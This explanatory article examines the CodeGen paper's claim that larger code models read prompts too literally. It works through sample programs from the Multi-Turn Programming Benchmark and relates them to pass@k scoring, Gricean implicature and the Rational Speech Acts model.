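# Over-literal interpretation of prompts by larger code models

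## How a code model turns a prompt into a program

A code model is a language model trained largely on program code. It takes a text prompt and continues it with code. The prompt can contain comments, a task description, a function name, or code that a programmer has already written. The intent is what the programmer wants the finished program to do, and the prompt only partly expresses it. Sometimes the resulting code matches a word or a familiar form in the prompt but doesn't do what the programmer wanted.

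Salesforce Research reported an odd case of this when it released CodeGen, a family of code models. On some problems, the largest model did much worse than one about a sixth of its size. *CodeGen* (Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to the larger model "taking the prompt literally" and gives two examples, one about a number that belonged in a text string and one about the word "return". Both examples come from models trained only to predict the next piece of text.

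### Next-token prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word, a bracket or a run of spaces. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

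Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make text from the training set as probable as possible. Salesforce's *CodeGen (CodeGen-Mono 16B)*, the public description of the largest Python model in the family, describes this training procedure. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log P over the tokens that actually came next in the training text. This loss does not depend on whether a program runs or does what someone asked for.

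A model with only this training is a base model. According to *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2026), it learns the statistical regularities of programming languages, including syntax and common coding patterns. Unlike the CodeGen models, most coding assistants now in use have also had instruction training, on requests paired with suitable responses.

To produce a program, software repeatedly runs the model on the text so far, picks one token according to the model's probabilities, and adds it to the text. This process is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 squares both and rescales them to about 0.94 and 0.06. Nucleus sampling limits the choice to the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of, say, 0.95.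 Because the picks are random, the same prompt can yield a correct program on one run and a broken one on the next, so a single printed sample is weak evidence of what a model usually does.

A base model also has no built-in signal that the job is done. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, the OpenAI model whose descendants powered GitHub Copilot. When the researchers tested Codex, they had to cut off its output wherever a new line began another function, class, comment, condition or print statement, because otherwise it went on to write more functions that nobody had asked for.

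### Why a comment works as an instruction

A base model only continues text, so a bare request often doesn't work. BigCode's public description of SantaCoder, a base model with 1.1 billion parameters, warns that commands such as "Write a function that computes the square root" do not work well. It advises users to phrase the request as it would occur in source code, for instance as the comment "# the following function computes the sqrt". Users can also write the function's first line and a short description, called a docstring, and leave the body to the model. Salesforce likewise recommends writing English prompts as comments.

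Code models probably learn to turn comments into code from their training files. Programmers often write a comment and then, beneath it, the code it describes. The comment makes some continuations far more probable than others, so a model has to learn the connection to predict the code well. Nijkamp and colleagues propose this explanation but do not claim to have established the mechanism. They call the signal noisy and weak, since only some files show the pattern and many comments are inaccurate, uninformative or in the wrong place. They did not train on a curated set of comments matched with code. For a base model, then, a comment is one of several clues about what code comes next, along with the earlier lines of the program.

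Nijkamp and colleagues' measurements of perplexity give some indirect support for this. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. A perplexity of 3 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among three tokens. They used HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems from the Codex paper, and separated the problems that a model solved at least once in 200 attempts from those it never solved. For the largest Python model, the prompts of the solved problems had an average perplexity of 3.12, against 3.40 for the unsolved ones. For the smallest, the gap was wider, 3.78 against 5.18. They treat low perplexity as a proxy for understanding the user's intent, which seems generous, since perplexity measures how familiar the wording is and a hard problem may simply come with an unusual description.

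### Wording and intent

Familiar wording can still be ambiguous. One HumanEval problem asks for a function that takes a list of whole numbers and returns "the sum of all of the odd elements that are in even positions". Given the list 5, 8, 7, 1, a person who counts positions from one, as most people do outside programming, looks at the second and fourth elements, 8 and 1. Only the 1 is odd, so the answer is 1. Python counts positions from zero, so the even positions hold 5 and 7, and the answer is 12.

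Both readings fit every word of the request. The worked examples in the prompt settle which one is meant, since the first gives 12 for this list. Without them, a programmer would have relied on the convention of the language and a guess about who was asking. Chen and colleagues report that a single sample from the Codex model with 12 billion parameters solved this problem with probability 0.17. They do not break down the failures, so the figure can't show how often the counting caused them.

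### Judging code by running it

Running the code reveals the difference between 1 and 12, which is easy to miss when reading it. This is the main argument for judging generated programs by tests, which supply an input and check the output against the right answer. The older practice of comparing a generated program's text with a reference solution works badly because very different programs can do the same thing. Chen and colleagues found that incorrect programs often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones did. HumanEval therefore comes with tests, 7.7 per problem on average, and a program counts as correct only if it passes all of them.

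The share of generated programs that pass is the pass rate. A related measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k programs passes. To estimate it for a problem, the tester generates n programs, where n is at least k, and counts the number c that pass. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k programs out of n, and C(n−c, k) of those choices contain only failures. So

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

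and a benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

Suppose a model writes five programs for a problem and two of them pass, so n = 5 and c = 2. For k = 1 the formula gives 1 − 3/5 = 0.4, which is the pass rate. For k = 2 there are ten possible pairs, three of which consist of two failing programs, so the result is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Computing 1 − (1 − 0.4)² from the pass rate gives 0.64 instead, and Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. In practice n is much larger. They used 200 programs per problem, as did the CodeGen team.

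One failed sample doesn't show that a model can't solve a problem. The largest Python CodeGen model scored 29.28% on HumanEval with one sample per problem (k = 1) and 75.00% with 100 samples (k = 100), so for a large share of the problems it could write a correct program but usually didn't.

Tests, like prompts, can fail to capture what the user intended. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) notes that pass@k measures correctness only against the available tests, which may not cover the full specification. Tests can also reject correct code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, describes OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks. The audit examined a subset of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject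 correct submissions. Evaluators therefore need to check that a test captures the intent before concluding from a failure that the model missed it.

### The CodeGen models

The CodeGen models came in four sizes: 350 million, 2.7 billion, 6.1 billion and 16.1 billion parameters. When researchers talk about a model's scale, they mainly mean this number, though the term usually also covers the amount of training data and computation. Larger models predict text better, and the improvement is fairly regular. For Codex, Chen and colleagues found that the loss on unseen code fell in proportion to N^−0.13, where N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the tokens. Multiplying the number of parameters by ten therefore lowers the loss by about 26%.

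Nijkamp and colleagues trained each size in three stages, and each stage started from the model that the previous one had produced.

- CodeGen-NL learned from The Pile, 825 GiB of mostly English text. Code from GitHub, the site where programmers share software, made up 7.6% of it.
- CodeGen-Multi continued on about 119 billion tokens of code in C, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript and Python.
- CodeGen-Mono continued on 71.7 billion tokens of Python alone, which the team had collected from GitHub in October 2021.

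The training objective was next-token prediction throughout. The two "literal" failures come from comparing CodeGen-Mono at 16.1 billion parameters with CodeGen-Mono at 2.7 billion, so both models were trained on the same kinds of data in the same order.

These systems are now dated. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). That is about 174 times as many as the largest CodeGen model, although Kimi uses only about 104 billion of them at a time. HumanEval is also dated. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, reports that frontier models score 95% or higher on it and attributes most of the remaining errors to faults in the dataset.

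### The Multi-Turn Programming Benchmark

HumanEval gives the model the whole task at once. To test what happens when a user builds up a program step by step, the CodeGen team wrote a second test, the Multi-Turn Programming Benchmark. Four of the researchers composed its 115 problems without consulting online resources. The problems cover mathematics, strings, arrays, algorithms, data science and other topics. Each has at least three turns, and a turn is an English instruction that the model sees as a comment. No single turn may give away the whole task, so "Perform linear regression on x and y" would not be allowed, because a model could solve the problem from that line alone.

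The model receives the first instruction and writes some code. The benchmark adds the second instruction below that code, and the model continues from all the text so far, including its own code. After the last turn, the benchmark joins all the pieces into one program and runs it. A mistake in the first turn therefore stays in the program, and later turns have to build on it.

HumanEval tests a function by calling it by name with test inputs. In this benchmark, the model starts from scratch and may not define a function, so the researchers put the test inputs in the instructions. For example, the template "Define a string named 's' with the value {var}" becomes a different prompt for each test case. The last instruction is always to print the result on the screen, and the benchmark adds a print command if the model's code lacks one. The comparison with the right answer is lenient about types,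 so a program that prints the text "12" passes when the answer is the number 12.

Every problem has five test cases, and the team drew 40 samples for each, which makes 200 programs per problem and 23,000 per model. The average pass rates, in per cent, were these:

| Model | 350M | 2.7B | 6.1B | 16.1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-NL | 0.23 | 15.31 | 19.37 | 30.33 |
| CodeGen-Multi | 4.09 | 20.82 | 25.51 | 26.27 |
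| CodeGen-Mono | 16.98 | 38.72 | 43.52 | 47.34 |

Splitting the task across several prompts helped models of every size. When the researchers joined the same instructions into a single prompt, the largest CodeGen-Mono model's score fell from 47.34% to 38.74%. Training on more code generally helped too. One exception, which the paper doesn't discuss, is that at 16.1 billion parameters, CodeGen-Multi did worse than the CodeGen-NL model it started from.

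Within each row of the table, the pass rate rises with every step up in size. No row shows inverse scaling, the term McKenzie (2023) uses in *Inverse Scaling* for performance on a task getting worse as scale increases. But the largest CodeGen-Mono model's average pass rate over 115 problems is less than nine percentage points higher than that of the model with 2.7 billion parameters, so the smaller model could still do better on many individual problems.

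## Two problems on which a larger model did worse

To see how size changes a model's behaviour, Nijkamp and colleagues looked for problems in the Multi-Turn Programming Benchmark on which the 16.1-billion-parameter and 2.7-billion-parameter versions of CodeGen-Mono had very different pass rates. Where the larger model did much worse, they call it "inflexible" and attribute its failures to reading the prompt literally. An appendix prints one program from each model for four problems. The larger model did much worse on "Reverse digits" and "Matrix condition number", and the smaller model did much worse on "Cup swap" and "Detect digits". All eight programs are short enough to work through by hand.

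### Reverse digits

The task is to reverse the digits of a number using a stack, a list from which a program removes the most recently added item first. In the printed example, the first instruction is to set "num" to 100 "as a string", meaning as text. Python marks text with quotation marks, so "100" is a sequence of three characters, while 100 is a single number.

| Turn | Instruction, in short | 2.7B model | 16.1B model |
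|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start an empty `stack`; set `num` to 100 as a string | `stack = []` and `num = "100"` | `stack = []` and `num = 100` |
| 2 | Add each character of `num` to `stack` | `for i in range(len(num)): stack.append(num[i])` | `for i in num: stack.append(i)` |
| 3 | Starting from an empty `result`, move characters from the end of `stack` to `result` | `while len(stack) != 0: result += stack.pop()` | `while len(stack) > 0: result += stack.pop()` |
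| 4 | Convert `result` to an integer and print it | `print(int(result))` | `print(int(result))` |

In the smaller model's program, the stack ends up holding the characters "1", "0" and "0". The program removes them from the end, so `result` becomes "001". Converting this to an integer drops the leading zeros, and the program prints 1, which matches the answer in Salesforce's published benchmark file.

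The larger model's program stops at the second turn. A `for` loop needs something it can step through, such as a string or a list, so Python raises a type error when the loop is given the integer 100. The program prints nothing, and the benchmark's lenient comparison of types doesn't help because it applies only to printed answers.

The larger model's program failed only because it lacked quotation marks around 100 in the first turn. With them, it would also have printed 1, and its loop over `num` is, if anything, neater than the smaller model's. The smaller model's loop would also have crashed on an integer, because it calls `len(num)`, which fails on integers.

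The model could have repaired the mistake in the second turn. By then, the prompt included both the model's own line `num = 100` and an instruction about each character in `num`. Looping over `str(num)`, which converts the number to text, would have suited both, but the model wrote code that fits only the instruction. It had no error message to go by, since the benchmark runs the program only after the last turn. In an earlier version of the paper, from before the 16.1B model had finished training, Nijkamp and colleagues raise the possibility that an early error makes the code in later turns worse, but report that they did not systematically see this. The sample is consistent with that, since its last three turns are what a model might well write after a correct first turn, and the problem appears only when the program runs.

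In the caption, Nijkamp and colleagues describe the fault as the larger model assuming a type when it assigns a number, which seems accurate. "Literal" is an odder word for it, since the instruction includes "as a string" and the code doesn't follow it. The prompt's punctuation may have contributed. It has quotation marks around the variable names, which don't need them in Python, but not around 100, which does need them here. The paper doesn't test whether this mattered.

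### Matrix condition number

In the second problem, the program has to decide whether the condition number of a matrix is below a threshold. The condition number measures how unevenly a matrix stretches vectors. It is the greatest stretch divided by the least. The matrix in the printed example has the rows (3, 2) and (2, 3). It turns the vector (1, 1) into (5, 5), a stretch of 5, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, a stretch of 1. These are the two extremes, so the condition number is 5/1 = 5. The threshold is 1, so the right answer is "False".

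Both models set up the matrix and the threshold the same way. The third instruction is to compute the condition number and "store as result". The smaller model writes `result = np.linalg.cond(my_matrix)`, using a function from the numerical library NumPy. The larger model uses the same function but names the variable `condition_number`.

The fourth instruction is to check whether the result is smaller than `t`, the threshold: "If yes, return 'True', otherwise return 'False'." The smaller model writes a comparison that prints "True" if `result < t` and "False" otherwise. It correctly prints "False". The larger model defines a function, `check_condition_number`, that takes a condition number and a threshold and returns True or False. Defining a function in Python doesn't run it, and the program never calls this one, so it never makes the comparison.

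The word "return" is also a Python keyword, which hands a value back from a function to the code that called it. Nijkamp and colleagues point out that the larger model reproduces the word from the prompt and that the keyword is valid only within a function. Anywhere else it is a syntax error, and Python refuses to run any part of the program. A model that uses the keyword must therefore also write a function to contain it. The program lacks one more line, `print(check_condition_number(condition_number, t))`, which would have produced the right answer.

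The benchmark adds a missing print command to the last turn by editing the program's syntax tree, the structure Python builds from code before running it. This allows for a habit from Jupyter notebooks, an interactive programming tool that displays the value of a final expression without a print command. If the larger model had ended with the bare comparison `condition_number < t`, the program would have printed the truth value False, and the checker would have accepted it as the text "False" because it is lenient about types.

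A function definition doesn't have a value of this kind, and printing the function would only display a description of an object in memory. For the program to pass, the benchmark would have to call the function with the right two arguments, which the rule as described doesn't do. The paper does not say how the rule treats a definition, and gives no test result for this program. The program's failure is therefore inferred from the code, though the paper does list it among cases where the larger model underperforms.

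The prompt is partly at fault. According to the paper, the last instruction of every problem is to print the result, but here it is to "return" it. At least one other problem in the Salesforce file, "Check array sum", also ends with an instruction to "return". Nijkamp and colleagues say that the intent was an executable program, and the first three turns, all plain commands, support that reading. Still, the prompt doesn't mention printing, and a programmer could reasonably have answered the fourth instruction with a function.

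A third problem, "Matrix determinant", ends with almost the same sentence but has "print" where the other two have "return". Comparing the three problems would therefore nearly isolate the effect of that word. If "return" leads the larger model to write a function, the model should leave functions uncalled much more often in "Matrix condition number" and "Check array sum" than in "Matrix determinant". The paper doesn't report results for individual problems, so this comparison still has to be made.

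The larger model also departed from the instructions in two ways that the paper does not mention. Its function returns the truth values True and False, where the prompt has the words in quotation marks. This is harmless because the checker would accept either, and quotation marks are an unreliable guide in these prompts anyway. For example, another instruction in the same problem is to assign 'the number "1"' to `t`, and both models correctly wrote 1 without the quotation marks.

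The other departure matters more for the claim. The larger model ignored the instruction to store the value as `result`, which the smaller model followed, and named its variable `condition_number` instead. It then took "the result" in the fourth instruction to mean that variable. This reading was sensible but not literal, since a strict reader would have looked for a variable named `result` and found none, though the same model read a verb in the prompt strictly within the same two turns.

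This problem is also a weak test of whether a model understood the task. A condition number can never be below 1, because the greatest stretch is at least as large as the least. With a threshold of 1, the answer is "False" for every matrix. The benchmark file's five test cases use thresholds of 1, −1, 2, 100 and 0.5, and the expected answer is "False" in all but the third. A model that always wrote a program printing "False" would score 80% on this problem.

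### Two problems on which the larger model did better

Nijkamp and colleagues say that larger models usually correctly interpret prompts that smaller ones misread, and they give "Cup swap" and "Detect digits" as examples.

"Cup swap" is based on the game in which a ball lies under one of several cups and someone swaps the cups repeatedly. The variable `pos` holds the ball's position, and `swap` lists the swaps. In the printed example, the ball starts under cup B, and the swaps are "AC" and "CA". Neither involves B, so the ball stays where it is.

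The first instruction is to define "pos" with "B" and "swap" with the list of swaps. The larger model creates the two variables correctly. The smaller model writes `pos = ['B','swap']`, a single list in which "swap" is just a word, so the program leaves out the actual swaps. The caption mentions only this mistake, but there are more. The third instruction is to go through the elements of "swap" and, whenever one contains "pos", update "pos" with the `move` function from the previous turn. The smaller model puts this loop inside a new function, which it never calls. Inside the loop, it compares each element with the text 'pos' instead of the value of the variable `pos`. It also tests whether the two are equal instead of whether the element contains the other. The program wrongly prints the list from the first turn.

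The larger model also failed "Matrix condition number" because of an uncalled function, but here the instruction for that turn contains neither "return" nor "function". Both words occur one turn earlier, in the request for `move`, so the earlier wording or the code that followed it may have played a part. In the comparison with 'pos', the smaller model treats the quoted word in the prompt as a piece of text rather than the name of a variable. This may be the most literal reading of a prompt among all the mistakes in the eight programs.

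The larger model's program loops over the swaps directly and changes `pos` whenever a swap involves it. It correctly prints "B". The printed example is easy because no swap involves B, so the program never has to use `move`. But the code also works on a harder test case in the file from Salesforce, where the ball starts under A and the swaps are AB, BC, CA, BC and AC. The ball moves to B, to C and back to A, stays there for the fourth swap, and ends under C, which is the expected answer.

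In "Detect digits", the program has to pick out the strings in a list that contain a number. The list in the printed example is 'abc' and 'abc10', so the answer is a list containing only 'abc10'. The smaller model's function loops over the characters of a string but returns True or False after checking only the first. Both strings begin with "a", so the program prints an empty list. The larger model uses Python's `any` function, which checks all the characters, and gets the right answer.

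This mistake would make the smaller model's function fail four of the problem's five test cases. It would pass the other, in which every string that contains a digit also starts with one. The mistake seems to recur. The earlier version of the paper has a different program that the 2.7B model wrote for the same problem with a different list, and Nijkamp and colleagues report that it too failed to detect digits at arbitrary positions. The 6.1B model got that one right. There are therefore two printed samples of this weakness in the smaller model, but only one of each of the larger model's failures.

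Nijkamp and colleagues count "Detect digits" among the prompt misinterpretations that larger models overcome, but it looks more like a programming error. The instruction is to check whether a string contains a number. The smaller model's function is evidently an attempt to do that, but its loop stops too early. "Cup swap" is the better example of a misreading.

### How far the samples support the claim

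Over the whole benchmark, 47.34% of the larger model's 23,000 programs were correct, against 38.72% of the smaller model's, a difference of about 1,980 programs. Each problem accounted for 200 programs per model. Even if the larger model had always failed on "Reverse digits" and "Matrix condition number" and the smaller model had always passed, these two problems would have reduced the larger model's lead by only 400 programs, or 1.7 percentage points. The failures could therefore be real and regular but have little effect on the average.

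Nijkamp and colleagues deliberately selected problems with a large gap between the two models, which is a reasonable way to find interesting failures but cannot show how common they are. They do not say how large the gap had to be, on how many problems the smaller model did better, or how many of those cases involved anything like a literal reading. They also leave out both models' pass rates on the four problems they illustrate.

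The wording of the claim varies too. Nijkamp and colleagues write in the main text that initializing a number "always results in an integer", despite the request for a string, but in the caption to the sample they write that they "often observe" the larger model assuming the type. Perhaps "always" refers to this one problem and "often" to the benchmark in general, but they don't say so. All five inputs for "Reverse digits" are whole numbers, so an integer in the first turn would crash the larger model's program on all of them. If the model always made this mistake and never repaired it later, its pass rate on the problem would be zero, which someone could check.

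Pass rates alone would not reveal some cases of the same mistake. In another problem, "Sum string numbers", the first instruction is to store two numbers, such as 111 and 222, as strings, and the next is to convert them to integers. A model that stored them as integers would disobey the first instruction and still pass, because converting an integer to an integer changes nothing. Someone would have to read the code to find out how often a model ignores "as a string".

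It is also uncertain whether size is the cause. The comparison involves just one trained model of each size, and two models can differ on a particular problem because of accidents in their training. According to the training settings that Nijkamp and colleagues list, the 16.1B model also used batches twice as large as the 2.7B model did, for the same number of steps in all three training stages. It therefore processed about twice as much text and code, much of it repeated. Luck in sampling is a lesser worry, because with 200 independent programs a pass rate near 50% has a standard error of only about 3.5 percentage points, and a really large gap would be well outside that.

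The 6.1B model would help to separate the effect of model size from that of extra training, because it had the same batch size and number of steps as the 16.1B model. If it handled "as a string" and "return" about as well as the smallest of the three, the extra training could hardly be the whole explanation. However, the paper prints none of the 6.1B model's programs for the two problems on which the largest model did worse.

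The benchmark also contains more direct tests of literal reading than the two problems in the appendix, apparently by accident. In "Maximum subarray", one instruction in the file from Salesforce is to store a sum as `sum_subarry`, and the next is to print `sum_subarray`. A program that used both names exactly as written would crash, so a model has to correct the typo to pass. In "Max edge triangle", the prompt has variable names with hyphens, such as "two-edges". Python treats a hyphen as a minus sign, so the model has to change the name, for example to `two_edges`. If larger models take prompts more literally, they should do worse than smaller ones on instructions like these. The paper has no results for either problem.

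Anyone with enough computing power can run these checks, because Salesforce has released the trained models, the problem file, and scripts for sampling and running the programs. To test the claim about strings, one could generate 200 first turns of "Reverse digits" with each of the four sizes of CodeGen-Mono and count how many put quotation marks around the number. To test the claim about "return", one could do the same with the last turn of "Matrix condition number", once with the original wording and once with "return" changed to "print".

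## What it means to read a prompt literally

Taking a request literally usually means doing exactly what someone said and missing the point. Nijkamp and colleagues use "literally" for both of their examples, but neither quite fits that meaning. The larger model didn't do what the prompt said in "Reverse digits", and it stuck too closely to one word of the prompt in "Matrix condition number".

### Three faults under one label

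An overridden instruction is an explicit requirement that a model does not follow, producing a default pattern instead. A default pattern is the continuation most common in the model's training data for that kind of context. A wrong-sense keyword is an ordinary word in the prompt that the model treats as a programming keyword, or a programming keyword that it treats as an ordinary word. A letter-only reading satisfies the exact words of a request but misses its evident purpose.

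The last of these is the everyday sense. Suppose a programmer writes the comment "write today's date to the log file", and the model continues with code that opens the file in Python's "w" mode, which erases the existing contents. The log file now contains the date, as requested, but has lost the earlier entries it was meant to keep. Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, give a conversational example in which a version of GPT-3 replied to "Have you seen my phone?" by saying that it had, which doesn't help someone looking for a phone. Specification gaming, in which behaviour satisfies a stated objective without achieving the intended outcome, has the same form.

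Comparing the program with the prompt distinguishes the three faults. If the program does what the prompt says, with each word taken in the sense the user meant, but is still useless, the fault is a letter-only reading. If the program doesn't do what the prompt says in that sense, but would be correct under another established sense of a word, the fault is a wrong-sense keyword. If no other established sense would make it correct, the fault is an overridden instruction. Editing the prompt gives a further test, because each fault should respond to a different change.

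| Fault | Does the program do what the words say? | Edit that should help |
|---|---|---|
| Overridden instruction | No, in any sense of the words | Stress the requirement, or change the context that favours the default |
| Wrong-sense keyword | Only in a sense the user didn't mean | Replace the word with a synonym |
| Letter-only reading | Yes | State the missing requirement |

The integer case is an overridden instruction, because the integer 100 is not a string. The larger model did read the prompt "literally" in that it copied 100 exactly as written, but it disregarded the meaning of the sentence. The definition of an overridden instruction also includes a cause, the pull of a default pattern. A single sample can't establish that cause; it shows only that the model broke the instruction.

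The "return" case is harder to classify. If the user meant "report True or False", the larger model mistook an ordinary verb for a Python keyword. If the user meant the keyword, the function does what was asked but is never called, so the model followed the wording of the request and missed its purpose. The first interpretation fits better with the benchmark's convention that the last instruction prints the result. Under either interpretation, the output follows a word of the prompt too closely, so this is the only one of the two cases that resembles literalness.

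The smaller model errs too, making the reverse mistake when it uses the text 'pos' in "Cup swap".

### What a sentence means and what a speaker means

The philosopher Paul Grice worked out much of the vocabulary for this kind of misunderstanding. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* explains, he distinguished what a sentence means in general from what a speaker means by it on a particular occasion, which depends on the speaker's intentions. "Could you close the door?" has the form of a question about ability, but the speaker usually wants the listener to close the door.

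In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) uses "implicature" for something a speaker conveys without saying it. In one of his examples, a driver standing beside a car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by has said only that the garage exists, but the driver will gather that it is probably open and has petrol to sell.

Grice explains this by assuming that people in a conversation normally cooperate. They give as much information as the purpose requires, avoid saying what they believe is false, stay relevant, and try to be clear. A remark about a closed garage would be irrelevant, so the passer-by presumably thinks the garage is open. He also knows that the driver can work this out and has done nothing to prevent it, so the driver can conclude that he meant that the garage is open. The passer-by could cancel the implicature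 without contradicting himself by adding "but I don't know whether it's open".

These expectations apply to actions as well as talk. Grice points out that someone who needs four screws while mending a car expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. Programmers have similar expectations of generated code. Much of what makes code useful, such as running or leaving other files alone, goes unstated because a cooperative helper would take it for granted.

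To work out an implicature, a listener must first establish what the speaker said, which can require choosing between senses of a word. Grice's example is "He is in the grip of a vice", which could mean either that the man has a bad habit or that a tool is holding part of his body. A model that takes a keyword in the wrong sense makes its mistake at this first stage, whereas in a letter-only reading it understands what was said but gets wrong what was implied.

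Overriding an explicit instruction conflicts with both a literal and a sympathetic reading of the prompt. Suppose a prompt asks for `num` to be set to 100 "as a string". A user who would be happy with an integer has no reason to add "as a string", so a reader who considers why those words are there will conclude that the type matters later in the program. A strict reader and a sympathetic one would both write `num = "100"`.

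### The Rational Speech Acts model

Grice's account explains why listeners draw such conclusions but doesn't give probabilities. *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) formalized a version of it mathematically. *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank) later set out the general form, called the Rational Speech Acts model. The model has three steps, each using the result of the one before.

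To apply the formula to programming, let w be a program the user might want and u the request. P(w) is the prior probability, or how likely the user is to want w before making the request. T(u, w) is 1 if the request is literally true of the program and 0 if it isn't. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the values on the right must be rescaled to add up to 1.

A literal listener rules out every program that the request doesn't fit and otherwise goes by the prior:

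P_Lit(w | u) ∝ T(u, w) × P(w)

A speaker who wants a particular program prefers requests that would lead this literal listener to it:

P_S(u | w) ∝ P_Lit(w | u)^α

The number α determines how strongly the speaker prefers the more informative request. A pragmatic listener then reasons backwards from the request to the program that would have led such a speaker to make it:

P_L(w | u) ∝ P_S(u | w) × P(w)

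Suppose a club lists its members in the order they joined, and its secretary asks for code to "sort the list by surname". Program A sorts by surname and leaves members with the same surname in the order they joined. Program B sorts by surname and then by first name. Both satisfy the request because both put the surnames in order. The secretary could instead have said "sort the list by surname, then first name", which fits only B. Assume the two programs are equally likely at the start and α is 1.

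The literal listener gives A and B a probability of 1/2 each after hearing the shorter request, and would give B a probability of 1 after hearing the longer one. A speaker who wants A can use only the shorter request, so she uses it with probability 1. A speaker who wants B chooses between the shorter and longer requests with weights of 1/2 and 1, so she uses the shorter one with probability 1/3. A speaker who wants A is therefore three times as likely to use the shorter request as one who wants B. The pragmatic listener infers that someone who wanted the first names sorted too would probably have mentioned them, and gives A a probability of 3/4 and B 1/4.

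The result depends on the prior. If users wanted B four times as often as A, the same calculation would give A only 36%, up from 20% before the request. The result also depends on the effort of speaking, which Goodman and Frank allow for. If the extra words halved the weight of the longer request, A's probability in the original example would fall from 75% to about 67%. The secretary may also never have thought about members with the same surname, in which case her silence on first names is no evidence of a preference.

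If a program contradicts the request, T(u, w) is 0, so the literal listener gives it a probability of 0, which stays 0 through the next two steps no matter how strong the prior is. Both listeners would therefore reject `num = 100` for "as a string", however often programmers assign plain integers. The model doesn't cover the integer case, but it does address problems like the date in the log file. The "return" case needs an extension that Goodman and Frank describe, in which the listener is also uncertain about what particular words mean and infers their meanings together with the speaker's intention.

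The evidence for the model comes mostly from simple games. Frank and Goodman showed people three objects that differed in two features, such as colour and shape. They told them that a speaker had used one word, such as "blue", to pick out an object, and asked them to bet on which one. To measure the prior, they asked a separate group to bet when the speaker's word was one that nobody knew. The model's predictions correlated with the listeners' bets at 0.99, or at 0.87 without the easy cases in which it predicted 0 or 100.

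Requests for programs are much less constrained than this, because a listener has to think of the relevant alternatives, which can be the hard part. According to Goodman and Frank, most five-year-olds in one experiment agreed that "some of the horses" had jumped a fence when all of them had, yet even three-year-olds can draw similar inferences when all the alternatives are in view. A literal answer may therefore come from not considering what else the speaker could have said.

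### Implied meaning and model size

Ruis and colleagues ran an early large test of whether language models pick up implied meaning. They used 600 short exchanges in which the reply implies yes or no. In one, Esther asks Juan whether he can come to her party on Friday, and he says he has to work. The researchers added "which means no" to one copy and "which means yes" to another, and counted the model as correct if it gave the "no" version a higher probability. For two chat models whose probabilities they couldn't obtain, they scored the model's written answer instead. Guessing would score 50%, and people averaged 86.2%.

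The researchers compared base models with models that had undergone two kinds of instruction training. In one kind, all the training examples from a dataset share a single instruction. In the other, each example has its own. Some of the scores, in per cent, were these:

| Model | Training | No worked examples | Five worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere 52B | base | 58.5 | 65.1 |
| GPT-3 175B | base | 57.7 | 68.7 |
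| Flan-T5 11B | one instruction per dataset | 60.8 | 61.7 |
| Cohere-command 52B | one instruction per example | 60.2 | 75.4 |
| text-davinci-001 | one instruction per example | 72.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-4 | one instruction per example | 81.8 | 82.0 |

Without worked examples in the prompt, size made little difference to base models. The only series that improved significantly with size there was an instruction-trained one from OpenAI, which rose from 56.5% for the smallest model to 72.3% for the largest. With worked examples, some base models also improved as they grew, but slowly. GPT-3 gained about 0.04 percentage points per billion parameters between 6.7 and 175 billion, compared with 0.15 for Cohere's instruction-trained models between 6 and 52 billion. These results don't suggest that larger models took the replies more literally.

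Instruction training made more difference than size, provided that the instructions were varied. The two Cohere models are the best comparison, since Ruis and colleagues say they differ only in that training. With five worked examples, the instruction-trained model scored about ten points higher. OpenAI did not publish its exact methods, so its models are weaker evidence about the cause. Instruction training also didn't eliminate purely literal readings, since the model that gave the unhelpful answer about the phone had been trained this way too.

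Later results mostly agree about the effect of size, with some complications. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) compared five models' interpretations with people's and found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o came closest, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse. These models differ in training as well as size, so the study compares weaker models with stronger ones and doesn't isolate the effect of size.

*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B matched people's perfect score on scalar implicatures, such as the step from "some" to "not all". On implicatures from naturally occurring language, every model except Llama 3.3 70B did worse than chance. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B got every scalar item right even when the researchers withheld the speaker's sentence, so the perfect scores may reflect a preference for "not all" regardless of what the speaker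 said. Tests of implied meaning need a check like this to detect models that reach the intended reading without using the speaker's words.

### Literal readings of "some" and "or"

Models can also read more literally when they reason longer before answering. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that write out their reasoning first, varying only the amount of reasoning. Given "Some boys play", a model had to decide whether the speaker believes that not all boys play. In 30 of 40 open models, reasoning reduced at least one of two non-literal readings, "some" as "not all" and "or" as "not both". In OpenAI's GPT-5, the "not all" reading was 20.6 percentage points less common at high reasoning effort than at minimal effort.

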